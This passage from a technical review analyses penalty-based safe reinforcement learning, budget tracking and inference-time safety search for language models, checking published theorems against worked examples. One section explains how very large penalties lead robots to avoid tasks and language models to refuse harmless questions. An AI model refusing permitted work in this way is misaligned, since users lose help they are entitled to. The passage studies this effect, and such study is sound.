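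The stated threshold is slightly too low. The H* steps start at the irrecoverable state in the assumption, but one step earlier in the proof, at the action that leads there. With H* = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma requires w > 0.11. Suppose an agent can either stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 on each of two steps and then fail. At w = 0.15, failing is worth 1.9 in discounted reward minus 1.2 in discounted penalty, or 0.7, so the agent chooses to fail. Replacing H* with H* + 1 corrects the error and raises the threshold to 0.23.

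With the correction, the two papers require nearly the same penalty. For a delay of 10 steps at γ = 0.9, the penalty must be worth 21.9 at the moment of failure in Thomas and colleagues' setting and 22.9 in Massiani and colleagues'. The second figure is higher because an agent in that setting can still collect a reward of 1 on the step when it fails.

Thomas and colleagues also extend the result to agents that have to learn how their environment behaves. Each agent's model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and the agent assumes the worst state in the set. Suppose the set always contains the true next state, and some action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ) even under this pessimistic assumption. Then the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. Far from the training data, the sets have to be large, so there may be no such action, in which case the guarantee doesn't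 apply.

The practical algorithm departs from the theorem by averaging over several learned models, because assuming the worst was too conservative and discouraged exploration. It also calculates w from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, and looks 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.99. At this discount factor, a 10-step delay matters little. For rewards between 0 and 1, the corrected threshold is only about 0.12 per step. On simulated running robots that must not fall over or hit their heads, the algorithm earned competitive rewards with far fewer violations than several model-free methods. The theorem alone doesn't explain this result, because the algorithm doesn't meet its conditions.

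*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) reuses the threshold argument, including its assumption that a violation soon follows an irrecoverable state. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the argument to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

### Environments with chance events

Massiani et al. and Thomas et al. both assume deterministic dynamics. In a stochastic environment, an unsafe action may lead to failure only occasionally, so the penalty must be larger to deter it. Suppose an agent can finish a task with a reward of 0 and no risk, or with a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of failure. The risky option has an expected penalty of 0.01·p, so p must exceed 100 for the agent to prefer the safe option. If the chance of failure is one in a million, p must exceed a million.

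The viability kernel's counterpart in such environments is the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it in the set. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues keep the agent in this set with a filter instead of a penalty. The filter replaces any action that might take the agent out of the set. They prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter can earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. But the set may be empty. If a robot can slip in any direction at every step, and some sequence of slips ends in lava, no policy can rule out failure.

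*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) includes these environments by defining safety differently. It calls a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from every starting state, whether that minimum is zero or 40%.

They study tasks without discounting, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. A delay doesn't shrink the penalty here, but it still matters because the agent collects other rewards, or avoids other costs, along the way. Two properties of the environment set the size of the penalty:

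- The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it.
- The controllability, C, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, find the state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

The Minmax penalty is the reward that the agent receives on reaching an unsafe state:

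R̄ = min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D/C},

where R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The reasoning is that a less safe policy can gain at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D in other rewards, as long as the reward range includes zero, and that it fails more often by at least C from some state. A penalty larger than the ratio of the two makes the less safe policy worse from that state.

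If two policies are equally safe, as two routes around the same lava pit may be, C is zero under its literal definition and the formula is undefined. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say that deterministic tasks have C = 1, which is true only if the definition excludes pairs of equally safe policies. The reasoning above works with that exclusion.

### The chain-walk example

The paper illustrates the formula with a chain of four states, which are, in order, an unsafe state, the start, a middle state and the goal. At the start, the agent chooses which way to go, but with probability q it moves the other way. From the middle state, it reaches the goal with probability 1 − q on each step and otherwise stays there. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends, and the rewards after that are zero.

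When q = 0, the agent gets a total reward of −2 for walking to the goal and −1 for stepping into the unsafe state, so it chooses the unsafe state. The diameter is 2, the controllability is 1, and the rewards lie between −1 and 0, which gives a Minmax penalty of −2. This is the exact threshold, since the agent walks to the goal if the reward for stepping into the unsafe state is below −2.

When q = 0.25, an agent that heads for the goal fails 25% of the time, and one that heads for the unsafe state fails 75% of the time. The controllability is therefore 0.5. The diameter is still 2, so the Minmax penalty is −4. This penalty makes the agent head for the goal, but no penalty can bring the failure rate below 25%.

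The formula overstates the penalty this agent needs. Moving to the middle state subtracts 1 from the return, and getting from there to the goal takes 4/3 moves on average. The agent therefore prefers the middle state to the unsafe one once the penalty for failure exceeds 2.33.

| Chance of moving the wrong way, q | Lowest possible failure rate | Size of the Minmax penalty | Smallest size that works |
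|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 10 | 2.67 |

This contradicts the 2023 theorem's claim that any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. At q = 0.25, a penalty of 3 is below the supposed minimum of 4, yet the optimal policy is the safest one available. The theorem's other claim, that any larger penalty is enough, holds in this example.

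The same researchers later changed the claim. In a poster on *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe regardless of the task rewards. They state only that it lies between two bounds, which depend on diameter and controllability. They add that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do so efficiently in all large environments.

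### Estimating the penalty during training

Even without that difficulty, calculating D and C directly would require evaluating every policy from every state. The 2023 algorithm avoids this by having the agent track the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. When the agent enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with either the lowest value minus the highest value or the lowest reward, whichever is smaller. This works with any reinforcement-learning method that estimates state values.

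The shortcut sets C to 1, which is correct for deterministic tasks. For random ones, Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that accidental failures lower the value estimates and so gradually increase the penalty, but this doesn't always happen. In the example with a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the state values lie between 0 and 1, so the estimated penalty is about 1. With that penalty, the risky option is still worth about 0.98, so the agent has no reason to stop taking it and nothing pushes the lowest estimate down. The penalty would have to be about a hundred times as large to make the safe option better.

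The experiments show that the shortcut can still be useful. In a small grid with lava next to the starting position, the agent loses 0.1 per step and gains 1 at the goal, and a random action replaces its chosen one 25% of the time. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties of up to 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, large ones slowed learning, and the estimated penalty was a good compromise. When they varied the share of random actions from 0 to 50%, the agent learned larger penalties at higher shares. It also failed more often, as one would expect so close to the lava.

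Another experiment used a simulated robot that has to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles. Any collision ended the episode and, under the standard training method, TRPO, gave a reward of −1. Over 10 runs, replacing this reward with the estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. The comparison isolates the effect of the penalty fairly well, because the rest of the training method was the same. The safer robot still completed its task, but it earned less reward because the task also rewards moving directly towards the goal. Two methods that constrain expected cost, both with a cost limit of zero, still failed relatively often.

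In a simpler task with one large obstacle, the share of random actions had little effect on how often the robot failed. This result fits the theory only loosely. The robot had plenty of room to go around the obstacle, so a random action seldom made a collision hard to avoid.

In a newer paper from the group, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) simplify the shortcut by setting the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values. In the abstract, they support the method with experiments and do not claim that this penalty is an exact threshold.

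### Conditions that the thresholds depend on

All of these thresholds depend on rewards being bounded. If an unsafe path could earn arbitrarily large rewards, no fixed penalty would be large enough for every task. A developer who adds a bonus to the reward function therefore has to recheck the penalty.

The deterministic theorems also cover only viable states, where the agent still has a way to stay safe, because no penalty can help once failure is unavoidable. In random environments, even the safest option may carry some risk. Massiani and colleagues expect that if no state is completely safe, penalising failures would make the policy worse at its task, and they suggest limiting the risk instead. *ROSARL* keeps the penalty and accepts whatever failure rate the safest policy has.

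The delay before failure must also be bounded, and common physical models violate this condition. In a standard model of walking, a robot that starts very close to the edge of the viability kernel can take arbitrarily many steps to fall. This is generally true of models in which motion changes smoothly with position. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are unrealistic near the edge. Numerical studies of walking suggest that if a robot can avoid falling at all, it can stop within two steps. *ROSARL* has a similar condition, since its penalty is finite only if the diameter is finite.

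The agent also has to find an exactly optimal policy. A nearly optimal one may be unsafe, because discounting also reduces the effect of late failures on the training objective. At γ = 0.9, a policy that stays safe for 100 steps and then leaves the viability kernel loses only about 0.003% as much value, measured from the start, as one that makes the same mistake immediately. Its total score may be almost optimal even though it is certain to fail. Neural networks make this worse, because an update to values outside the kernel can also change values inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case.

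## Tracking a safety budget while text is generated

The robots in the previous section fail the moment they fall over or hit an obstacle. Harm can also build up, as when each sentence of a response reveals a little more of a dangerous recipe. A developer may then want to limit the total cost of a response to d and penalise the model once the total exceeds d.

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms choose an action from the current state alone, and the state usually doesn't include the cost the agent has accumulated. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) solved this by adding the remaining budget to the state. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".

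### The remaining budget as part of the state

The remaining budget, z, starts at d. After a step with cost c_t, it becomes

z_(t+1) = (z_t − c_t)/γ.

With a discount factor γ = 1, this is just subtraction. With a smaller γ, later costs count for less, and the division converts the remaining budget to the next step's units. While z is positive, the agent incurs its ordinary task cost, which measures how badly it does the task (for example, the negative of a reward). Once z is no longer positive, it receives a large penalty n instead.

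Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 1, and a response consists of four passages with costs of 0, 4, 3 and 5. The budget remaining after each passage is 10, 6, 3 and −2, so the fourth passage triggers the penalty.

Each run has its own budget, so a low-cost run can't offset a high-cost one. If half of an agent's runs have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 18, the average is 9, which satisfies an expected-cost limit of 10. With budget tracking and a budget of 10 per run, the runs with a cost of 18 exceed their budget and incur the penalty n.

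The agent also needs z to choose well. To go left exactly five times in the toy problem from the first section, it needs a count of how many times it has already gone left, which z provides. Sootla and colleagues show that the enlarged problem satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on this equation, so they can solve the enlarged problem without modification. Because the budget is an input to the policy, a trained policy can generalise to different budgets.

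### Why costs must not be negative

The penalty applies as soon as the running total passes d, whereas the original constraint limits only the final total. The two agree if costs are never negative, because a total that has passed d can't come back down.

When costs can be negative, the order of the passages matters. A response with a budget of 10 might contain a dangerous passage with a cost of 12 and a harmless one with a cost of −5. The total is 7 in either order, which meets the original constraint. But if the dangerous passage comes first, the remaining budget drops to −2 and the penalty applies. If the harmless passage comes first, the remaining budget rises to 15 and the dangerous passage fits within it. This is the safety compensation described in the first section, but within a single response.

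### How often the best policy overspends

With an infinite penalty, any policy that sometimes exceeds the safety budget has an infinite expected cost. In practice the penalty has to be finite, and the resulting violation rate follows from a short argument.

Suppose that the task cost lies between 0 and C, that the agent pays n once at the end of any run that overspent, and that some available policy never overspends. The expected total for this safe policy is at most C, so the total for the best policy is also at most C. If the best policy overspends with probability p, it pays at least n·p on average. So n·p ≤ C, and therefore

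p ≤ C/n.

With C = 10, a violation rate of at most one in a thousand requires n = 10,000. This figure comes from the simple bound R/λ in the section on rectified penalties, applied to overspending.

When outcomes are random, the bound can be nearly exact. Suppose C is 1 and n is 100. The safe option has a task cost of 1, and a risky option has a task cost of 0 but overspends 0.9% of the time. The risky option's average cost, including the penalty, is 0.009 × 100 = 0.9, so it is the better choice under the penalized objective.

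The only randomness in text generation comes from the model's own sampling, since each chosen token is appended to the text. A policy that could pick any response outright would therefore always stay within the safety budget once n exceeded C, because every response over budget would have a cost of n and some response within budget would have a cost of at most C.

A language model that samples from a softmax can't guarantee that it stays within the safety budget, because it gives every response a positive probability. If the safest available policy exceeds the budget with probability p₀, its expected total is at most C + n·p₀, and the bound becomes p ≤ p₀ + C/n. Raising n shrinks only the C/n term.

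### How InferenceGuard works

Ji and colleagues apply budget tracking to language models. Their method, InferenceGuard, keeps the model's weights frozen and searches for a response that is both helpful and within budget. They chose this over a Lagrangian method partly to avoid computing gradients through the language model, and partly because its multiplier is hard to tune for an almost-sure constraint.

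The state is the prompt, the text so far and the remaining budget. The task cost applies only when the response ends, but the safety cost can apply to unfinished text, so the search can drop a bad response early.

InferenceGuard uses a critic, a smaller network of about 0.7 billion parameters, to predict whether an unfinished response will finish within budget and what its final task cost will be. The critic takes the language model's internal activations and the remaining budget as input. To train it, the researchers sampled five responses to each training prompt from the frozen language model and scored them. Because the critic makes the two predictions separately, a developer can change n without retraining it.

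The search then builds the response in blocks:

1. It samples N continuations of 32 tokens from the frozen model. In the main experiments, N is 128.
2. It gives the penalty score n to every continuation that has used up its budget, and to every unfinished one that the critic expects to go over. The others receive their expected task cost.
3. If no continuation is acceptable, it samples again, and this time bars the tokens that the failed continuations had at the same positions. It makes at most two attempts per block.
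4. It keeps the best quarter and extends them, up to a maximum of 128 tokens, then returns the best finished response.

The frozen model generates all the text in blocks, so Ji and colleagues expect the text to stay close to the model's usual output without an explicit KL term.

### What the two theorems prove

The critic works with activations instead of text, so Ji and colleagues first have to show that this substitution is valid. In Theorem 1, they prove that the Bellman equation holds for any finite n, and that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. They also prove that a policy that is optimal when it reads the activations is optimal for the text, at least among policies that use the text only through those activations. The theorem assumes that the activations determine the costs and the next state exactly, which they build into their definition.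 It also requires bounded, non-negative costs and some continuity conditions.

Theorem 2 guarantees safety when the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost. This policy stays within budget almost surely and also solves the original constrained problem. If it had a positive probability of overspending, its expected cost would be infinite, because every run that overspends has infinite cost.

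The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that some policy has a finite cost. Under an infinite penalty, a policy has a finite cost only if it never exceeds the safety budget, so the theorem assumes that a perfectly safe policy exists and concludes that the best policy is perfectly safe. The assumption is the usual feasibility condition, but ordinary sampling from a language model doesn't meet it if any response exceeds the budget. A search can meet it by rejecting such responses.

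In probability theory, "almost surely" means with a probability of exactly one, but Ji and colleagues explain it as "with a probability approaching one". Theorem 2 proves the probability-one guarantee for an infinite penalty. For a finite penalty and an exact solution, the C/n bound describes how the probability approaches one. Neither result covers a search that examines 128 continuations at a time.

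### Why "almost surely" became 91%

The experiments used the Safe RLHF project's starting model, Alpaca-7B, and its final model, Beaver-v3, with prompts from the project's public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. A response counted as safe if its cumulative cost was at most 10.

Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the best, and with ordinary beam search, which keeps the best partial responses during generation. They ran each baseline with a linear penalty (usually λ = 5) and, separately, with the budget penalty. The table shows the share of responses within budget and the average reward, which measures helpfulness.

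| Method | Alpaca-7B: safe | Alpaca-7B: reward | Beaver-v3: safe | Beaver-v3: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best of 200, linear penalty | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best of 200, budget penalty | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, linear penalty | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget penalty | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
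| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Two other baselines, ARGS and RECONTROL, intervene at every token. RECONTROL hardly changed the safety rate. ARGS reached a safety rate of 98.4% on Beaver-v3 when guided by cost alone, but its average reward was 0.01, and its example outputs in the paper are barely grammatical.

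On Alpaca-7B, about one response in eleven still went over budget, even though the theorem guarantees that none will. One reason is that the search is finite. If both attempts at a block produce nothing acceptable, the algorithm continues anyway, and at the end it returns its best response even if that response is over budget. A developer could have it return a fixed refusal instead. If the cost model scored that refusal within budget for every prompt, all responses would be measured as within budget.

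The critic is also approximate. It accepts an unfinished response if it estimates a better than 50% chance of finishing within budget, so it can accept one with a 45% chance of going over. It learned from responses that the frozen model wrote without search, so its predictions describe what would happen if the model finished the response without search. But the Bellman equation in Theorem 1 requires the value under the best continuation.

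The retries seem to matter more than the critic. Beam search with the budget penalty and the same N kept 58.9% of Alpaca's responses within budget. InferenceGuard without the critic, which differs mainly in retrying with tokens barred, kept 88.1% within budget, and adding the critic raised that by three percentage points.

Barring tokens may also push the model into awkward wording. When asked how to make someone doubt their own abilities, Alpaca-7B with InferenceGuard and the critic answered that "there is no way to make someone else feel about themselves". The search also increases the time per response from 1.1 seconds to 71.

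Safety training mattered at least as much as the search. On the safety-trained Beaver-v3, even best of 100 with the budget penalty kept 97.2% of responses within budget. The 100% result was measured on a finite set of test prompts, and a later section covers how to interpret it.

The linear-penalty runs also show that a method can have a low average cost and still exceed the budget on many responses. On Alpaca-7B, beam search with N = 256 and a linear penalty had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard with the critic (−1.28 compared with −1.01), but kept only 52% of responses within budget. This doesn't show that budget tracking is better than any linear penalty, because a λ of 5 is much weaker than a penalty that outweighs every reward.

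Those averages are negative, but the theory assumes that costs are never negative. Ji and colleagues describe no step that sets negative scores to zero. If negative scores entered the running total, a harmless passage could have increased the budget for a later harmful one.

A single cost model also supplied the critic's training labels, guided the search and graded the final responses. The 100% therefore means that, for every test prompt, the search found a response that this cost model scored within budget. The paper prints sample responses but reports no human safety ratings, and it leaves jailbreak prompts to future work. The journal version, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), keeps the phrase "almost surely safe" in its title. It would be more exact to say that the optimal policy, if one exists, is almost surely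 within budget according to the cost model.

### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N needs no running budget, because each response is complete before anyone scores it. Pandit and colleagues use it with CS-RLHF. They draw N responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest

r − λ·max(0, c − d).

Their Corollary 1 guarantees that if at least one candidate has cost at most d, the selected response has cost at most d + ε when λ ≥ R_max/ε. The proof follows that of their training theorem and has the same gap, so λ must be twice as large if rewards can be negative.

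The paper adds that a primal-dual method with a fixed multiplier gives no such guarantee. But the same argument works for the linear penalty if λ is equally large, because a candidate within the limit then receives either no penalty or a bonus. The linear penalty differs in practice because a primal-dual method usually settles on a much smaller λ, and because the bonus makes the selection favour very low costs over helpfulness.

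A developer who doesn't want the slack ε can discard every candidate above the limit and return the most helpful of the rest. Subtracting a fixed M, larger than the range of rewards, from the reward of each candidate above the limit has the same effect.

Either way, the guarantee holds only if the model draws at least one safe candidate. If a single draw exceeds the limit with probability q, all N independent draws exceed it with probability q^N. To keep that probability at or below δ, N must be at least log δ/log q.

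| Chance that one draw is over the limit, q | Chance that all 10 are | Draws needed for one failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 90% | 35% | 66 |
| 99% | 90% | 688 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 6,905 |

When q is close to 1, best-of-N needs about 6.9/(1 − q) draws. In theory, the unsafe-output penalty required in training grows far more slowly. In the earlier example, raising q from 99% to 99.9999% increased the required M only from 2.15 to 3.07, whereas best-of-N would need 10,000 times as many draws, or about 6.9 million. But training would also have trouble finding such rare safe responses.

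The average of q over prompts predicts the failure rate poorly. Suppose q is 10% for 95% of prompts and 99% for the other 5%. Ten draws then all fail on about 90% of the hard prompts, which is 4.5% of all prompts. If every prompt instead had the average q of about 14%, ten draws would almost never all fail.

Alpaca-7B's results show this pattern. Nearly 30% of its single responses were within budget, but best of 500 with the budget penalty raised this only to 66%. Assuming the method returned a response within budget whenever it drew one, all 500 draws exceeded the budget on about a third of the prompts. With a 1% chance per draw, at least one of the 500 would have been within budget 99.3% of the time, so the chance must have been well below 1% on most of those prompts.

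Plain beam search did no better than best-of-N on Alpaca-7B, although searching in blocks should help with prompts for which acceptable responses are rare. If a response has four blocks and each has a 10% chance of being acceptable, only one complete response in 10,000 is acceptable, but a search that samples 128 continuations per block will nearly always find one. Beam search may have shown no advantage because the first block often commits the model to a harmful answer before the cost model can detect it.

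With N = 10, Pandit and colleagues report that over 90% of CS-RLHF's selected responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. If all prompts were alike, a 10% failure rate after ten draws would require q to be about 79%, which is unlikely for a model with safety training. More likely, a small group of prompts almost always fails, or the cost model passes some unsafe responses.

Drawing more candidates also gives the method more chances to pick a response that the cost model has scored wrongly. Pandit and colleagues therefore propose a softer version, which picks a candidate at random, with higher probability for higher scores. They bound how far errors in the reward and cost models can change the result. As the choice gets closer to always taking the top score, this bound grows with N, so a larger N is no longer always better. But Corollary 1 no longer holds for the softer version.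 With λ = 20, a candidate that exceeds the limit by 0.1 has a penalty of 2. If the only other candidate is safe and equally helpful, and probabilities are proportional to e^score, the method returns the unsafe one 12% of the time.

### Calibrating a multiplier for a frozen model

LARA, Chittepu and colleagues' method, also leaves the model frozen but aims only to satisfy a constraint on expected cost. It scores responses by r − λc and provides a way to choose λ before deployment.

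The calibration uses the closed form of the dual function, the ceiling D(λ) from the section on Lagrange multipliers:

D(λ) = β·E_x[log E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]] + λd.

The outer average is over prompts and the inner one is over the reference policy's responses, so a developer can estimate the whole curve from one set of samples without training a policy. The curve is convex, so a binary search finds its lowest point, where the expected cost under π_λ equals the limit. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in λ caused by using a finite calibration set. They note that the calibration may be inaccurate if deployment prompts differ from those in the set.

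They regard the calibrated λ as exact for methods that score whole responses, including best-of-N. It is exact for a method that samples from π_λ, but best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring response, which can give a very different result. Suppose unsafe responses have reward 1 and cost 1, safe ones have reward 0 and cost 0, and the reference policy is unsafe 5% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 10%, the calibrated λ is 0.925. An unsafe response then scores 0.075 and a safe one scores 0, so best-of-10 picks an unsafe response whenever it draws one, which happens 40% of the time, four times the limit.

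If λ had been slightly above 1, best-of-10 would instead have returned an unsafe response only when all ten sampled responses were unsafe. Developers who use LARA with best-of-N should therefore measure the cost of the selected responses and not rely on the calibration alone. LARA's good results in the earlier comparison with SafeDPO are experimental evidence for the method, but they don't make the expected-cost guarantee exact.

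### The same guarantee for distilled reasoning

*The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. A student rewarded only for correct final answers may reach them by bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the student calculates 4.7619 and then rounds it to the correct answer, 5.

The cost of each token is the negative logarithm of its probability under the teacher, so a step that the teacher finds implausible is expensive. These costs are never negative. But a limit on their total would penalise long reasoning, and a limit on the average over the whole response would let a student offset one bad step with many predictable words. The researchers instead require the average cost to stay within d at every point in the response:

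max over T of (c₀ + … + c_(T−1))/T ≤ d.

Because the maximum never decreases, a student can't make up for a violation with later text. But the constraint can still permit a very bad step late in a response. Under the paper's bound, the hundredth token may have a cost of up to 100·d if all the tokens before it had zero cost.

A student that crosses the limit receives a reward of −n. Zimmer and colleagues don't add the remaining budget to the state, because the text so far determines it and a language model reads all of that text. This matters in distillation because calculating the budget during use would require running the large teacher alongside the student. During training, one pass through the teacher gives the cost of every possible next token. The algorithm can then reduce the noise in its updates by averaging the immediate penalty over all of them instead of using only the sampled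 token.

The safety theorem has the same form as Theorem 2. As n grows, the optimal value converges, and if the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy meets the constraint almost surely. A student that samples from its full vocabulary can't satisfy the finite-value condition at any ordinary limit d. With 32,000 tokens, the teacher assigns at least one first token a probability of 1/32,000 or less, so that token costs at least 10.4. The student's softmax assigns it a positive probability, so if d is below 10.4, the student sometimes breaks the limit with its first token, and its value under an infinite penalty is minus infinity. In experiments on mathematics and coding, Zimmer and colleagues report far fewer violations and more correct reasoning than with the comparison methods, but some violations remained.

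## What a very large penalty does to training

The thresholds in the last four sections describe the best policy under a penalised objective. Training approaches that policy through many small steps. Each step samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the network so that above-average responses become more likely and the rest less likely. A very large penalty can make these steps much worse even if it leaves the best policy unchanged.

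### Flagged responses that training rarely samples

If the cost model flags 0.1% of responses and each update uses a batch of 512, about 60% of batches (0.999^512) contain no flagged response, about 31% contain one, and 9% contain more. Most updates therefore include no penalty, however large M is.

When a flagged response does turn up, it can swamp everything else. With rewards between 0 and 1 and M = 1,000, the other 511 responses can't earn 1,000 between them. The true average penalty is 1 per response, but a batch shows either 0 or at least 1.95. As a fraction of the true average, the standard error of a batch's average penalty is

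√((1 − p)/(Np)),

where p is the share of flagged responses and N is the batch size. Here it is 140%. M cancels out, so a larger penalty doesn't make the estimate more accurate. It only adds more noise relative to the reward. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 100,000 responses per update.

The problem gets worse as training makes flagged responses rarer. Once the cost model flags only one response in 100,000, 99.5% of batches contain no flagged responses, and training for helpfulness can push the rate of flagged responses back up before the penalty next appears.

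Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) warn in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that a large multiplier λ can make a single update change the network so much that learning becomes unstable. They divide the whole objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates similar in size. At λ = 1,000, however, this cuts the weight on the reward to about 0.1%, even in batches without a violation.

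In robotics, costs are also often heavy-tailed, because one failure leads to others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) gives the example of a robot that hits an obstacle and is then more likely to get into further danger. A few very bad runs can account for much of the average cost, which makes batch estimates even noisier.

A graded cost gives more information per batch than a yes-or-no flag. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, inside a learned video simulator. Another network predicts the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step, and the cost of an attempt is the average of the 16 highest predictions, so near misses also count. But the limit then applies to predictions. The selected policy had a mean predicted cost of 0.101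 against a limit of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* acknowledges that this doesn't establish that a deployed robot meets the original constraint.

### Penalties under group normalisation

PPO trains a second network to predict how well a response will score, and compares the actual score with the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, does without that network. As *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) describes, it samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and normalises their rewards:

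A_i = (R_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Take a group of eight with one flagged response, and suppose that all eight have the same reward before the penalty. The penalty puts the mean M/8 below the safe responses. The flagged response is then 7M/8 below the mean, and each of the others is M/8 above it. The variance is

(1/8)·[(7M/8)² + 7·(M/8)²] = 7M²/64,

so the standard deviation is √7·M/8. Dividing by it gives the flagged response a score of −√7, or −2.65, and each of the others 1/√7, or +0.38. M has cancelled out. (Some software divides by seven when it calculates the variance, which gives −2.47 and +0.35.)

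If the rewards differ, the scores approach these values as M grows. Two safe responses whose rewards differ by Δ get scores about 3Δ/M apart, so a large penalty almost removes differences in helpfulness from the scores. The table shows a group with one flagged response, four helpful safe responses and three refusals. Before the penalty, the refusals earn 0 and the other responses earn 1.

| M | Flagged answer | Helpful safe answer | Refusal |
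|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 2 | −1.98 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.51 | +0.20 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

At M = 2, training makes refusals less likely. At M = 10 it makes them more likely, and at M = 1,000 it encourages refusals and helpful answers equally, when rounded to two decimal places.

This happens only in groups that contain a flagged answer. If the model gives flagged answers to a prompt 0.1% of the time, 99.2% of groups have none, and training rewards helpfulness as usual. If it gives them 20% of the time, 83% of groups have at least one. When every answer in a group is flagged, subtracting the mean removes the penalty completely. If the model gives flagged answers 99% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups, and those groups train the model only to be helpful.

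Normalisation also limits how safe a large M can make the policy. In the two-action example, a group contains at most two different scores, so every M above 1 gives identical normalised scores. GRPO adds its KL term separately, after normalisation. When violations are rare, the one flagged response in a group scores −√(G − 1), and this balances the pull of the KL term at approximately

odds of a flagged response = (q/(1 − q))·e^(−√(G − 1)/β),

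if training follows the exact gradient. In the earlier formula for the best policy, the exponent contained M − R, and here √(G − 1) takes its place. With q = 20%, β = 1 and groups of eight, the agent settles at an unsafe rate of about 2%, whether M is 6.52 or 1,000. The exact optimum at M = 6.52 was 0.1%. With β = 0.1, the floor is far below one in a billion and makes no practical difference.

### Agents that avoid the task

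An agent also has to practise a task before it can do it safely. Suppose a robot that is learning to cross a room still falls on 5% of its attempts. It earns 1 for crossing and loses M for falling, so an attempt is worth 0.95 − 0.05·M on average. Standing still earns 0, so it is the better choice once M exceeds 19. With more practice the robot would stop falling, and crossing would be the best policy at any M. But training responds to the robot's current performance, so the robot may learn to stand still and never get that practice. The slower learning that *ROSARL* found with large fixed penalties is a milder form of this problem.

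Language models can learn to refuse for the same reason. Suppose the cost model flags 5% of a language model's answers to a harmless question, and the language model can't predict which ones. If an answer has a reward of 1 and a refusal has a reward of 0, refusing becomes the better choice once the penalty M exceeds 20. The exact optimum doesn't have this problem because a policy that could predict the flags would avoid only the flagged answers.

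SafeDPO's extra refusals of harmless prompts and CS-RLHF's loss of helpfulness at λ = 30 both fit this explanation, but neither result isolates the effect of the penalty's size. Training the same model with several values of M and counting its refusals of harmless prompts would test this directly.

*SafeDojo* measured the effect of the penalty's size more directly, by varying only the initial weight on the safety cost in one simulated robot task. A robot arm had to complete the task, ideally without touching an obstacle.

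| Initial weight | Completed the task | Completed it without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Raising the initial penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.6 halved the completion rate and more than halved the rate of safe completion. The algorithm adjusts the weight during training, but it had little time to do so. The update rule lowers the weight by at most 0.01 per update, so going from 0.6 to 0.2 takes at least 40 updates, and the runs lasted between 20 and 100. A bad initial penalty can therefore do lasting damage even when the algorithm adjusts it.

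### Normalising reward and cost separately

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse the normalisation problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When developers combine reward and cost before normalising, the effective weight on each component is

its chosen weight × its standard deviation ÷ the standard deviation of the combined score.

The last factor depends on all the weights, so raising the penalty on one constraint also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. Their method, Constrained GRPO, normalises each component first and then combines the results. *SafeDojo* does the same, with the score

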